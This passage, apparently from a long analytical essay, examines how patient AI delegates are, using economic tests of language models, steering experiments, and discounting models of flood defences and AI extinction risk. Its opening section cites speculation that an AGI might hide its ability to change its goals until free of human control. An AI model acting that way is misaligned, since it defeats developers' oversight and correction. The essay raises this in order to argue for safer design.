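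Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent can be consistent without a constant discount rate if it attaches its weights to dates and never resets them. Miller and Yampolskiy's AGI could make itself consistent this way by rewriting its utility function on Monday to keep counting delays from Monday. On Tuesday it would still value the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it would wait as planned.

An AI with time-inconsistent preferences might be unable to make them consistent, since its creators may have blocked changes to its goals for safety reasons. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might then try to bind its future self, for instance by limiting the information available to it later, or hide its ability to change its goals until it was free of human control. This is speculation, but it gives developers a reason to follow Miller and Yampolskiy's advice and choose a time-consistent utility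 function if they can. Developers would still have to choose a rate, because an agent that discounts welfare at 50% a year is as consistent as one that discounts it at 0.1%.

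## How patient are current language models?

No setting shows how patient a language model is, so researchers infer it from the model's choices, usually between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. From a series of these choices, they calculate an *implied interest rate*, the yearly rate that best fits them.

The most detailed measurements come from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of economic decision-making. It covers sixteen models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, released between May 2024 and November 2025.

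### A hundred dollars now or more later

The researchers told each model that it was choosing for a user, who could have $100 right away or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The prompt gave no interest rate and no information about the user's finances. For each delay, the researchers raised the later sum in small steps. The five-year offers, for instance, went from $111 to $250 a dollar at a time. They asked every question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the trials, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

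With continuous compounding at 5% a year, $100 grows to $128.40 in five years. A model that takes $100 now over $128 or less in five years, but waits for $129 or more, has an implied discount rate of about 5%.

The table shows five of the sixteen models. The overall rate is the single rate that best fits the choices across all four delays. The last column is calculated from the five-year rate.

| Model | Overall rate | One-month rate | Five-year rate | Lowest five-year offer worth waiting for |
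|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% | $122 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% | $128 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | $134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% | $157 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% | $188 |

GPT-5 mini was the most patient of the sixteen models overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an overall rate between 3.8% and 7.5%.

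Suppose the choice is between $100 now and $150 in five years, a return of 8.1% a year. GPT-5 mini waits for the $150, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually takes the $100. Based on their five-year discount rates, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and three other Claude models would also take the $100. One of the three is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with a rate of 9.0%, but Claude 4.5 Opus, which Anthropic released the same autumn, would wait. Someone who delegates this choice without specifying a discount rate may not realize that the outcome depends on which version of the model she uses.

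### Were the choices consistent?

A best-fitting rate exists even for a model that answers at random, so Fish and colleagues also calculate a *reliability score*. For each later sum, they record how often the model chose to wait. A perfectly consistent model would never wait for less than a certain sum and would always wait for more. The score is one minus the average gap between this ideal pattern and the model's choices. A perfectly consistent model scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5.

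All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. GPT-5 reached 0.98. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.80 overall and only 0.76 on the five-year choices, so it would sometimes wait for the $150.

A separate *competency score* measures whether the model can apply a rate that somebody gives it. For this test, the researchers added to the prompt that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular annual interest rate, from 1% to 20%. At 3%, for example, $100 now is worth $116.18 in five years, so the model should turn down $116 and accept $117. The researchers chose offers close to the cutoff. The fifteen models tested answered between 94% and 100% of the questions correctly.

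This is the most useful result for anyone who wants to use an AI delegate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 both scored 1.00, so both can do the arithmetic. Their implied rates differ greatly because the models behave differently when nobody specifies a rate, and a principal can remove that difference by stating one in a single sentence. However, the test used single, simple questions, and a delegate that manages a fund for months has many more opportunities to drift from its instructions.

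The implied rates also changed little when the researchers added a name for the user. They tested six models with a one-year delay and 36 names associated with black or white Americans and with men or women. Differences between models accounted for about 98% of the variation in the rates. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rates differed between any of these groups, averaging 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's. The model would therefore need an offer about 80 cents higher to wait when the user had a woman's name.

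### Why a short wait can look expensive

Gemini 3 Pro Preview required only about $2.10 extra to wait a month for $100, though its one-month rate of 24.8% makes it look extremely impatient. In one of 20 trials, it refused $105. Its stated reasons were that cash in hand helps with emergencies, that the later payment might fail, and that $5 was not worth the trouble of waiting.

These reasons are about risk, access to cash and inconvenience, and none of them involves caring less about the user's welfare next month. Inconvenience affects the yearly rate most over short delays, because it may be the same however long the wait is. If the inconvenience is as bad as losing $1, it adds about 12 percentage points to the yearly rate over one month but only 0.2 points over five years.

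Fish and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind for why one-month rates tend to be the highest. Another team has proposed hyperbolic discounting, which would also produce high rates over short delays. Neither explanation fits every model. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell from 12.1% over one month to 6.1% over a year, then rose to 8.3% over five years. The rate for o4-mini was lowest over one month, at 3.1%, and highest over five years, at 4.7%.

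### What a choice about money reveals

A choice between two sums of money doesn't measure pure time preference, so comparing these figures with Stern's δ of 0.1% doesn't show that language models care much less about the future than he did.

Suppose the user can earn 5% a year on her savings, so that $100 invested now will grow to $128 in five years. A delegate that gives her future and present welfare equal weight should therefore take the $100 now rather than $120 in five years, even though the choice looks impatient. A model's implied rate of 5% may likewise reflect an estimate of the return she can get elsewhere rather than impatience, just as Millner and Heal's savers all end up trading present for future money at the market rate.

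The best choice also depends on the user's circumstances. If she owes money on a credit card at 20% a year, paying off $100 today saves her $249 of debt in five years, so she should take the $100, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually does. If she has no debts and her savings earn 3%, she should wait for the $150, which is GPT-5 mini's usual choice. The prompt doesn't include these details, so the spread in the models' rates may partly reflect different assumptions about the user.

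Inflation also complicates the comparison, because the offers were in ordinary dollars and the economists' discount rates are for constant prices. If GPT-5's answers allow for 2% inflation, its 4.9% rate is about 2.9% in real terms. That is close to the British Treasury's new rate of 3%, but we can't infer δ from it, since many combinations of δ, η and growth give the same rate.

We also can't infer from these results how the models would value distant public harms. A million dollars of damage a century away would be worth about $22,000 today at 3.8%, and about $11 at 11.4%. But the longest delay in the experiment was five years and all the choices were about one person's money, so a model might reason quite differently about flood defences.

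Fish and colleagues treat their scores mainly as a way to rank models and leave open whether the implied rates apply in other settings. They found some evidence of a wider pattern for a separate test, in which models traded off a company's revenue against equal pay for its workers. AI companies whose models favoured equality more in that test also had models that leaned more strongly towards the Democratic Party in other studies. They report no comparable check for patience.

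### Are the models more patient than people?

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. It measures discounting by k, the parameter in the hyperbolic formula, with delays counted in days. The models had values of k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 in a human comparison group, so they discounted the future three to eight times less steeply.

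These values of k are on a different scale from the yearly rates in *EconEvals*. The next table converts both into the present value of $100 received in 100 days.

| Who or what chose | Measured rate | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison group | k = 0.013 | $43 |
| Models in Rios-Sialer and colleagues | k from about 0.0016 to 0.0043 | $70 to $86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Fish and colleagues | 11.4% a year | $97 |
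| GPT-5 mini in Fish and colleagues | 3.8% a year | $99 |

The least patient model in one study thus looks more patient than any in the other. Some of this gap probably comes from the method, since a questionnaire with 27 fixed choices measures patience much more coarsely than offers that rise a dollar at a time. The models differ too. Rios-Sialer and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba that runs on a laptop.

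Patience on this questionnaire may also mean different things in people and models. No ordinary investment turns $70 into $100 in a little over three months, so anyone who isn't short of cash gains by waiting. People who take the smaller sum may need the money, distrust the promise or give in to temptation. A model has no bills to pay, and its patient answers may only mean that it has learned to compare returns, as a financial textbook would recommend.

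When two related models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the one with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) became more biased towards the present and the one with 8 billion became more patient. Implied discount rates may therefore depend on settings that users seldom think about. For example, Fish and colleagues left extended reasoning off in the newer Claude models and on in GPT-5.

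### Choices that make no sense at any rate

In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). Without a deadline, the ten-year option is a good one, since even $100,000 amounts to a return of about 17% a year on the $20,000. But some prompts set a deadline of one to five years for the results. Only the six-month option could then pay out in time, so a model should choose it however patient it is.

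Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option between 47% and 53% of the time, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Its choices depended on the order in which the prompt listed the two options. The deadline did not affect its choices, so counting every choice of the later reward as a sign of patience would have wrongly made the model look fairly patient.

Larger models did much better. Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule of thumb that failed when the deadline was further away. With no deadline, Qwen3-4B kept the same preference when the order changed, so a simpler test would have missed the problem.

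Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a different irregularity in a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers. They varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting, then worked out which combinations made the model equally likely to choose either option. The extra payment needed to reach that point fell as the delay grew.

This is incoherent. Suppose a model wants at least $110 in a month to give up $100 now, but will accept $105 in a year. It prefers $105 in a year to $100 now, and $100 now to $109 in a month. To be consistent, it should prefer $105 in a year to $109 in a month, even though the $105 is less money and comes later. No positive discount rate can justify that. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, did demand more for longer delays, although it hardly discounted over short ones.

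These findings conflict less than they appear to. Fish and colleagues found coherent choices mostly in large commercial models, and the worst failures come from a small model. The larger models in the deadline test also did well. An implied discount rate for a small model may be meaningless unless researchers check that the model reacts sensibly to delays and deadlines. It is still unclear whether a large model reacts the same way when the subject or the instructions change.

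### Changing a model's patience with a prompt

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) adapted experiments on human patience and compared several models with a sample of people. They measured how much each model's choices changed between prompts that emphasized the future and those that emphasized the present.

Two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt emphasized the future. However, they only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were helping. The models that handled the prompts correctly also favoured the future when they answered as AI decision-makers.

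The last result is a reason to be careful about the role a prompt assigns, because a model may choose one way for itself, another for a user, and a third when it imitates a typical person. Fish and colleagues asked only about choices for a user, so their rates are the most relevant to delegation. Their finding that names make little difference is compatible with the effect of future-oriented prompts, because a name gives almost no information about how patient somebody wants to be.

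A principal might also ask an AI system to give more weight to her long-term interests without naming a discount rate. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how this can go wrong in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They created 100 fictional American voters and had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) vote for them on public policies. The models either predicted how each person would vote or estimated how each result would affect her over time, in some versions with a score for every five-year period up to 30 years. The researchers then combined the scores themselves, varying the weight on later periods.

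Giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's own opinions. On issues where experts disagree, the share of GPT-4o's predicted votes that matched its direct answers rose from 63% to 83% when long-term interests dominated. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, which brought the votes closer to expert opinion. But all four models' own answers already matched expert opinion on every issue where experts agree, so this improvement may be the same shift towards the models' own opinions.

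The experiment measured the effect of the weights the researchers chose, not how patient the models are. Its results make sense because the model supplied the long-term scores, and nobody could check what a policy would do to a fictional voter 25 years later. The more weight the later years get, the more the decision depends on the model's guesses. A principal who asks an AI delegate to be more patient may therefore also be giving its opinions more influence.

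### Changing it from the inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change Qwen3-4B's preference without changing the prompt. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that distinguishes a preference for the short term from one for the long term. They then pushed the numbers in that direction while the model was running. This technique is called *steering*.

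At the most effective setting, the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4. A model that had been equally likely to give either would choose the long-term answer about 77% of the time. Pushing the model towards the short term made short-term answers more likely. In free text, the model wrote about overall strategy when pushed towards the long term and about urgent problems when pushed towards the short term. Pushing too hard made the writing worse.

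The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because they tested one small model, mainly on financial choices. Steering only makes the model more or less inclined towards the long term, and nobody has used it to set a specific rate, such as 2%. The preference was easiest to read in layer 26, with 99% accuracy, but steering worked best in layers 19 to 22, so finding where the model stores the information wasn't enough to show where to steer. For the moment, stating a rate in the prompt is simpler and far more precise, at least with the large models that follow such instructions well. Steering might be more useful as a safeguard, and the researchers hope developers will one day be able to monitor a model's internal time preference and correct it if it drifts.

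### The missing test

All these experiments concern rewards within a single person's lifetime. No published study seems to have asked language models to weigh one generation's welfare against another's and calculated a discount rate from the answers. No one seems to have published rates like those in *EconEvals* for models newer than Claude 4.5 Opus either, although the deadline experiment included GPT-5.4.

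*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closest to testing patience across generations. It studies whether AI assistants pick up traits from human characters who resemble them, and it uses GPT-4.1 to classify answers as longtermist (focused on the far future) or neartermist. The questions include whether policymakers should rely on numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction. Someone can dismiss those estimates as guesswork and still think that a person born in 2200 matters as much as anyone alive today, so the classification supports no definite conclusion about δ.

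Researchers could test a model's patience directly by asking it to choose between curing 10 people of a painful illness now and curing a larger number of equally well-off people of the same illness in 100 years. The prompt would state that both cures are certain to work and that nobody can invest the money in the meantime. A model that chose the later cure for 12 people but not for 10 would have a δ of less than about 0.2%. A model that chose the later cure only if it reached at least 44 people would have a δ of about 1.5%, the value Nordhaus used in 2007.

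Training data probably includes a good deal about Stern and Ramsey, so models might recognize the question and give a textbook answer. The researchers would also have to observe how a model handles the same trade-off without the philosophy, for instance while managing a reservoir over two hundred simulated years.

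## Is an AI delegate's patience a value choice or a technical setting?

Suppose a town asks an AI delegate whether to spend $1 million on a flood wall. The town's engineers expect a large flood in sixty years, and think the wall would then prevent $5 million of damage in today's prices. The wall does nothing before then and needs no repairs. At a growth rate of about 2.7% a year, $1 million becomes $5 million in sixty years, so the wall is worth building only if the discount rate is below that.

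| Discount rate | Value today of the damage avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | $2.17 million | Build |
| 2% (the median economist) | $1.52 million | Build |
| 3% for 30 years, then 2.5% (Freeman and Groom) | $982,000 | Don't build |
| 3.5% throughout | $635,000 | Don't build |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus in 2007) | $201,000 | Don't build |

A developer might see the delegate's discount rate as a technical setting that engineers can adjust until the system works well. The argument that it is a value choice has four premises.

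1. Some long-term decisions reverse within the range of discount rates that informed people defend.
2. Facts about growth, risk and returns narrow that range, but don't reduce it to a single rate.
3. The choice among the remaining rates depends on disputed moral premises, such as how much a later person's welfare counts.
4. An AI delegate acts on some rate, even if nobody chose one.

If all four are true, the delegate can't advise the town without relying on one side of a moral dispute, even if its developer never thinks about the rate.

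### How much the facts can settle

Suppose reasonable people put δ between 0 and 1.5% and η between 1 and 2, and expect growth of 1 to 2% a year. The Ramsey rule then gives discount rates from 1% to 5.5%. They would all refuse to spend $1 million on a benefit sixty years away if it was worth less than $1.8 million, and all accept if it was worth more than $24.8 million. If they then learn that growth will be exactly 1.5%, their rates narrow to between 1.5% and 4.5%, and they disagree only about benefits between $2.4 million and $14 million, which still include the flood wall.

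The length of the delay makes a great difference to how much they disagree. The next table keeps growth at 1.5%.

| Delay | Everyone refuses to spend $1 million if the benefit is below | Everyone agrees to spend it if the benefit is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.08 million | $1.25 million |
| 20 years | $1.35 million | $2.4 million |
| 60 years | $2.4 million | $14 million |
| 100 years | $4.4 million | $82 million |

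A delegate that plans next year's road repairs can use almost any of these rates without doing much harm. Over a century, people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether to accept a benefit, and also about whether to accept one eighteen times as large.

Sometimes the facts settle the matter. If growth were 3%, nobody in the group would build the wall, because even a δ of zero would give a discount rate of at least 3%. They would all build it if growth were 0.5%. The town might also have a fund that earns a safe 3% and can't be spent on anything else. In sixty years, $1 million in that fund would grow to $5.9 million, more than enough to pay for all the damage, whatever anyone thinks about δ.

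Without such a fund, and with growth at 1.5% and η at 1, the wall is worth building if δ is below about 1.2%. The council can't determine whether δ is below that threshold from better growth statistics.

If a delegate recommends the wall on these figures, only a discount rate below 2.7% can justify its advice. If it recommends against the wall or never mentions it, the outcome for the town is the same as if it had applied a higher rate. But a delegate's answers to different questions may not fit any single rate, so it may not always act on one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that language models' time preferences were unstable across contexts, and concluded that developers should control them explicitly instead of leaving them to emerge from training. They call the question of whether a model has the right time preference "ultimately an alignment question", meaning that it concerns whether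 the system pursues what people want.

The argument also applies to an erratic delegate, which still approves some walls and rejects others. The people left without a wall have less reason to accept the result than if someone had chosen a discount rate and defended it.

### Most economists can accept 2%

If 77% of the economists surveyed in 2014 were comfortable with a 2% social discount rate, a developer could make that the default without settling the moral dispute, which on this view has little practical importance.

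However, most respondents were also comfortable with other rates. Their ranges ran on average from 1.1% to 4.1%, so a typical respondent could accept a rate at which the town builds the wall and another at which it doesn't. The delegate also can't tell from a 2% default how to revise the rate if growth slows.

Still, 2% is a sensible starting point, since fewer specialists object to it than to any other rate. A developer who adopts it for that reason has settled a moral disagreement by choosing the most widely tolerated answer, rather than by measurement. That may be fair, but the town council might prefer to vote on the rate.

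### Telling the delegate which rate to use

A principal can also state a rate. Leading models apply a stated interest rate almost perfectly in simple tests, so the council could write "use 2%" in its instructions. The council would then make the moral choice about the wall instead of the developer, which is a good reason to want delegates that follow such instructions. Patience remains a question of values, but one for the people whose money and houses are at stake to decide.

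The delegate can still misread an instruction like this. Suppose the council means 3.5% as a rate for constant prices, but the delegate applies it to dollars not adjusted for inflation. With inflation at 2%, the delegate discounts the damage by only about 1.5% a year in real terms. It values the wall at $2.1 million and recommends building it, although the wall would not be worth building at the rate the council meant.

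A stated rate also affects only the costs and benefits included in the calculation. If the delegate looks only at damage over the next thirty years, it will find no benefit from the wall and reject it at 2% or even at zero. The delegate also decides which options to shortlist and which distant risks to examine more closely. Its report to the council may show a correct calculation at 2% even though it neglected the distant future at every earlier stage. This is the best reply to the suggestion that a single sentence in a prompt solves the problem, and it applies most strongly to delegates that work for months with little supervision.

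### Comparisons that no rate can reverse

The philosopher Toby Ord has drawn attention to long-term comparisons that are *robust*, meaning that they give the same result at any discount rate. The town might choose between the wall and a drainage scheme that also costs $1 million but prevents $2 million of damage in year 20 and $3 million in year 60. The total benefit is the same, but some of it comes sooner, so the scheme is better at every positive rate and equally good at zero. In general, if one option's running total of benefits is never lower than the other's, no positive discount rate can make that option worse.

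Discounting also cancels out when two effects each scale the value of the whole future. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), for example, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long society should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and if people survive, their standard of living then stays constant forever.

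1. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption per person.
2. Suppose each year of using the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction. One more year of use then has an expected cost of 1% of 6, or 6% of a year's consumption.
3. The extra growth is worth 10% of a year's consumption, so society should carry on.
4. The cost and the gain both apply to every future year. Discounting shrinks them by the same proportion, and the answer is the same at any positive rate.

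As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and society eventually stops. With η at 1, it stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. With η at 2, it stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the risk has reached 4%. So in this model δ doesn't affect when society stops, but η, which is also partly a moral parameter, has a large effect.

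A delegate that first checked which comparisons hold across plausible discount rates would save its principal many pointless arguments about patience. But whether to build the wall at all depends on the rate, because the cost comes now and the whole benefit comes in sixty years. Climate policy and most other spending to prevent distant harm follow the same pattern.

### When the forecast matters more than the rate

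The engineers could easily be wrong about the date of the flood. If it comes in 40 years, the wall returns 4.1% a year and is worth building even at a discount rate of 3.5%. If it comes in 80 years, the return is 2.0%, and even a council that uses a 2% rate has almost no reason to build. An error of 20 years therefore matters about as much as the choice between the rates that most experts defend.

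Analyses of AI risk can be even more sensitive to forecasts. In Jones's simple model, raising the extinction risk from 1% to 2% a year raises the expected loss from one more year of AI use to 12% of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain. Under the model, society should then stop using AI at once instead of continuing for up to 40 years. Jones describes both risk figures as made up but thinks they surely fall within the range of real uncertainty.

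In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes AI is coming and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. His main case has a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. With that value and these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, even without counting future generations. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%.

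Jones discounts by about 1% a year. If the value of a life stays at $10 million, his equation puts optimal spending at about 16.8% of GDP with Stern's δ of 0.1% and 15.3% with Nordhaus's 1.5%. Switching between these two values of δ changes the answer by a fifth as much as halving the risk does. The effect is small partly because Jones leaves later generations out of his main case, so discounting covers only the ten years before the danger arrives. Once a planner gives later generations some weight, optimal spending rises by an amount that depends on the moral questions Jones sets aside in that case.

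*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares pauses in AI development over a much shorter period. In the main scenario of this October 2026 analysis, a one-month pause at the start makes survival about 12% more likely, or about 29% if developers use the pause to move computing power into safety research. After roughly sixteen months, a further pause does more harm than good because dangerous systems are already in use and new knowledge can reduce little of the remaining risk. The benefit depends mainly on how fast researchers learn. Even Nordhaus's 5.5% discount rate would reduce the value of a benefit by only about 7% over sixteen months.

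These examples show that a delegate with poor forecasts can do more harm than one with a debatable δ, so a town with a limited budget for advice should probably spend most of it on hydrology. Better hydrology would give the council a more reliable estimate of when the damage will occur and how large it will be, but the council would still need a discount rate to compare that damage with $1 million today.

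### Whether to build more powerful AI

The discount rate changes the answer in some published analyses of AI, such as the fuller model in Jones's paper on growth and extinction. In this model, AI brings a one-off risk of killing everyone and, if that doesn't happen, immediately makes consumption unlimited. With η at 2, even unlimited consumption adds only a finite amount of welfare. The planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date. Impatience and deaths lower the total weight of later years, while births raise it.

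Jones calculates the highest extinction risk that would be worth accepting, then repeats the calculation with the discount rate 1.45 percentage points lower, which is almost exactly the difference between Nordhaus's δ and Stern's. The table shows his results for η = 2.

| What AI does to death rates | Highest acceptable risk, baseline discounting | Highest acceptable risk, less discounting |
|---|---|---|
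| Nothing | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Halves them | 30.4% | 91.2% |

If AI makes people richer but not longer-lived, a more patient planner is more cautious, because extinction would destroy a future she values highly. At a 5% risk of extinction, the planner with baseline discounting goes ahead and the more patient one refuses. If AI also halves death rates, patience makes the planner less cautious. At a 50% risk, the less patient planner refuses and the more patient one goes ahead.

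With less discounting, the future without AI has an effective discount rate of 0.55% a year, so it counts for about as much as 180 years of present welfare. If AI halves death rates, the effective rate falls to 0.05%, and the future counts for about 2,000 such years. A 9% chance of 2,000 years is worth about 180 years, which is why the planner is willing to accept a 91.2% chance of losing everything.

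This result depends on a rate very close to zero and on a population that grows faster forever because fewer people die. If the rate before deaths is zero instead of −0.45%, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 52%. In his version with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. The reversal is therefore more believable than the exact figure. Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so people who think extinction is worse would accept less risk.

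*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers the case of no discounting. A future in which humanity never dies out then has infinite value, and one that ends has finite value, so the endless future is always better. This ranks two known futures, but a planner has to choose between gambles. A 90% chance of infinite value still has infinite expected value, so a planner can't use this argument to decide whether a 10% risk of extinction is too high. Jones avoids the problem by letting the discount rate approach zero without reaching it.

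In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by curing ageing and disease. In his model, a failed launch kills everyone. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk of failure, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

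The appendices to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for several rates of pure time preference, assuming an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Wait 3 years | Wait 29 years | Wait 56 years |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 10.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 12.5 years |
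| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.0 years |

(The risk falls by these percentages of itself, so a 10% fall takes it from 50% to 45% in the first year.)

Impatience here leads to a longer wait, because most of the benefit of a launch comes centuries later. At a 3% annual discount rate, 1,400 years of expected life have a present value of about 33 years, and 40 years of expected life have a present value of about 18. A launch with a 50% chance of success is worth about 16 years, less than the 18 people would have without it. With no discounting, the same launch is worth 700 years, compared with 40 if there is no launch.

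The discount rate matters most when safety research is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, choosing a 3% rate over no discounting changes the best delay by 29 years. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is about four years at any of these rates.

Bostrom also finds that discounting can have the opposite effect and shorten the best delay before launch. Suppose life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, as well as much longer. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay drops from 7.7 years at a 1.5% discount rate to 5.7 years at 5%. An impatient person has a reason to hurry, because every year of delay postpones a better life. A developer therefore can't make a delegate cautious about AI just by making it more or less patient, because the effect depends on what the delegate expects AI to do for people.

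The decision to count only existing people may matter more than any of these rates. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, though it might be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A delegate that used Bostrom's model would have to adopt a view about whose interests count before anyone set its discount rate.

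### How well the climate comparison fits

The flood wall resembles climate policy because most of the adults who pay for it will die before it does any good. The argument from impartiality between people doesn't apply to a delegate that manages one woman's pension. If she wants to spend more while she is young, her wishes have an authority that a present generation's wishes about its descendants lack. Whether a delegate should ever overrule her wishes is still a moral question, but not the one Stern and Nordhaus were arguing about.

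Climate models also state their discount rates, or at least the parameters behind them, whereas the council can only infer a language model's rate from its answers. After adjusting for 2% inflation, GPT-5 mini's implied rate for personal money is about 1.8%, and GPT-5's is about 2.9%. If those rates carried over to flood defences, GPT-5 mini would recommend building the wall and GPT-5 wouldn't, and neither recommendation would have to mention a discount rate. The council can at least ask any delegate for the break-even rate. If the report states that the wall pays only at rates below 2.7%, the council can see that its decision depends on the discount rate it chooses.

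One choice may also affect more people. Suppose a thousand towns each use the same model to decide whether to build a $1 million wall. An update that raises the model's implied rate from 2.5% to 3% could cancel all thousand walls, leaving the towns with $5 billion of extra damage sixty years later. If a thousand officials had decided separately, some would have built and others wouldn't, and their neighbours could have compared the results. A national treasury also imposes one rate on many projects, but the British Treasury publishes its rate, invites outside reviews and answers to ministers whom voters can remove. A developer's default may affect as many projects with none of these checks. The case for openness is therefore stronger for AI delegates than it was for climate models.

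AI could also change the facts used to set the discount rate. If it raised growth to 10% a year, the discount rate would be 10.5% (with δ at 0.5% and η at 1), and preventing $5 million of damage in sixty years would be worth only about $12,500 today. But people would be about 300 times as rich by then, and the town would probably have far more valuable buildings to lose. A delegate that used the growth forecast to raise the discount rate but left the damage at $5 million would be applying the forecast inconsistently.

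A delegate should also distinguish temporary extinction risk from recurring risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade, and no such danger afterwards. At a discount rate of 2%, this lowers the value of the wall from $1.52 million to $1.37 million, and the town should still build it. If the same risk recurs every decade, the chance that anyone is alive when the flood comes falls to 53%. The wall is then worth about $810,000, and the town should not build it. A delegate that turned a temporary danger into a permanent addition to its discount rate would reject the wall by mistake, even if the council had chosen δ carefully.

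## Whose patience should an AI delegate adopt?

Since facts alone don't settle whether the town should discount its flood wall at 1.4% or 3.5%, somebody has to choose. An AI delegate could take its rate from any of these sources:

- the discounting that the principal's past choices show
- the patience she would endorse if she thought it over
- equal weight for everyone's welfare, whenever people other than the principal bear the consequences
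- a default that the system's developer has built in
- a rate that a public authority has chosen

An AI delegate that follows its principal's past choices takes the descriptive approach from the climate dispute, applied to one person instead of a whole market. Giving the present and the future equal weight is Stern's prescriptive approach. Adopting the patience the principal would endorse lies between the two, because that patience is a fact about her but can't be inferred from interest rates.

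Neither a developer's default rate nor a public authority's rate has a counterpart in the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern. Nordhaus never argued that governments should use his discount rate because he had built the model. He and Stern disagreed about which rate a public authority should choose, so telling them to use whatever rate the authority chose would not have answered their question.

### What people do and what they would endorse

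The best argument for following a person's behaviour is that it is her money and her life. She also has to give something up when she chooses, so her choices may be better evidence of what she wants than her opinions are. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the dominant practice in the field as a version of this, in which researchers infer people's preferences from their choices and then build systems to satisfy them. Economists who think governments should defer to savers reason similarly.

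Benthall and Shekman raise the main objection, which is that people may want a fiduciary, an agent with a legal duty of loyalty and care, because they can't act in their own best interests. For example, a woman who hires an adviser because she overspends doesn't want the adviser to copy the spending habits in her bank statements.

Suppose Nadia and Omar can each take 10 days of holiday this year or 11 next year, and both choose the 10. If they were instead choosing now between 10 days in ten years and 11 days in eleven years, Nadia would choose the 11 and Omar would still choose the 10. Omar discounts at a constant 15% a year, so it makes no difference to him how far off the options are. Nadia discounts hyperbolically (with k at 0.15 a year), so she minds a one-year delay less the further off it is. A delegate that urges Nadia to wait can appeal to the plan she makes for herself when the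 choice is far off. It can't make that appeal to Omar, because his choices are consistent.

This difference matters for Puaschunder's argument, reported by Benthall and Shekman, that a fiduciary in charge of people's data may have a duty to correct their inconsistencies and to be "more rational, or even more patient, than they are". Correcting Nadia's inconsistency is fairly easy to defend. The charge of paternalism is strongest when the fiduciary is more patient than Omar, because it then replaces his view of his own life with somebody else's.

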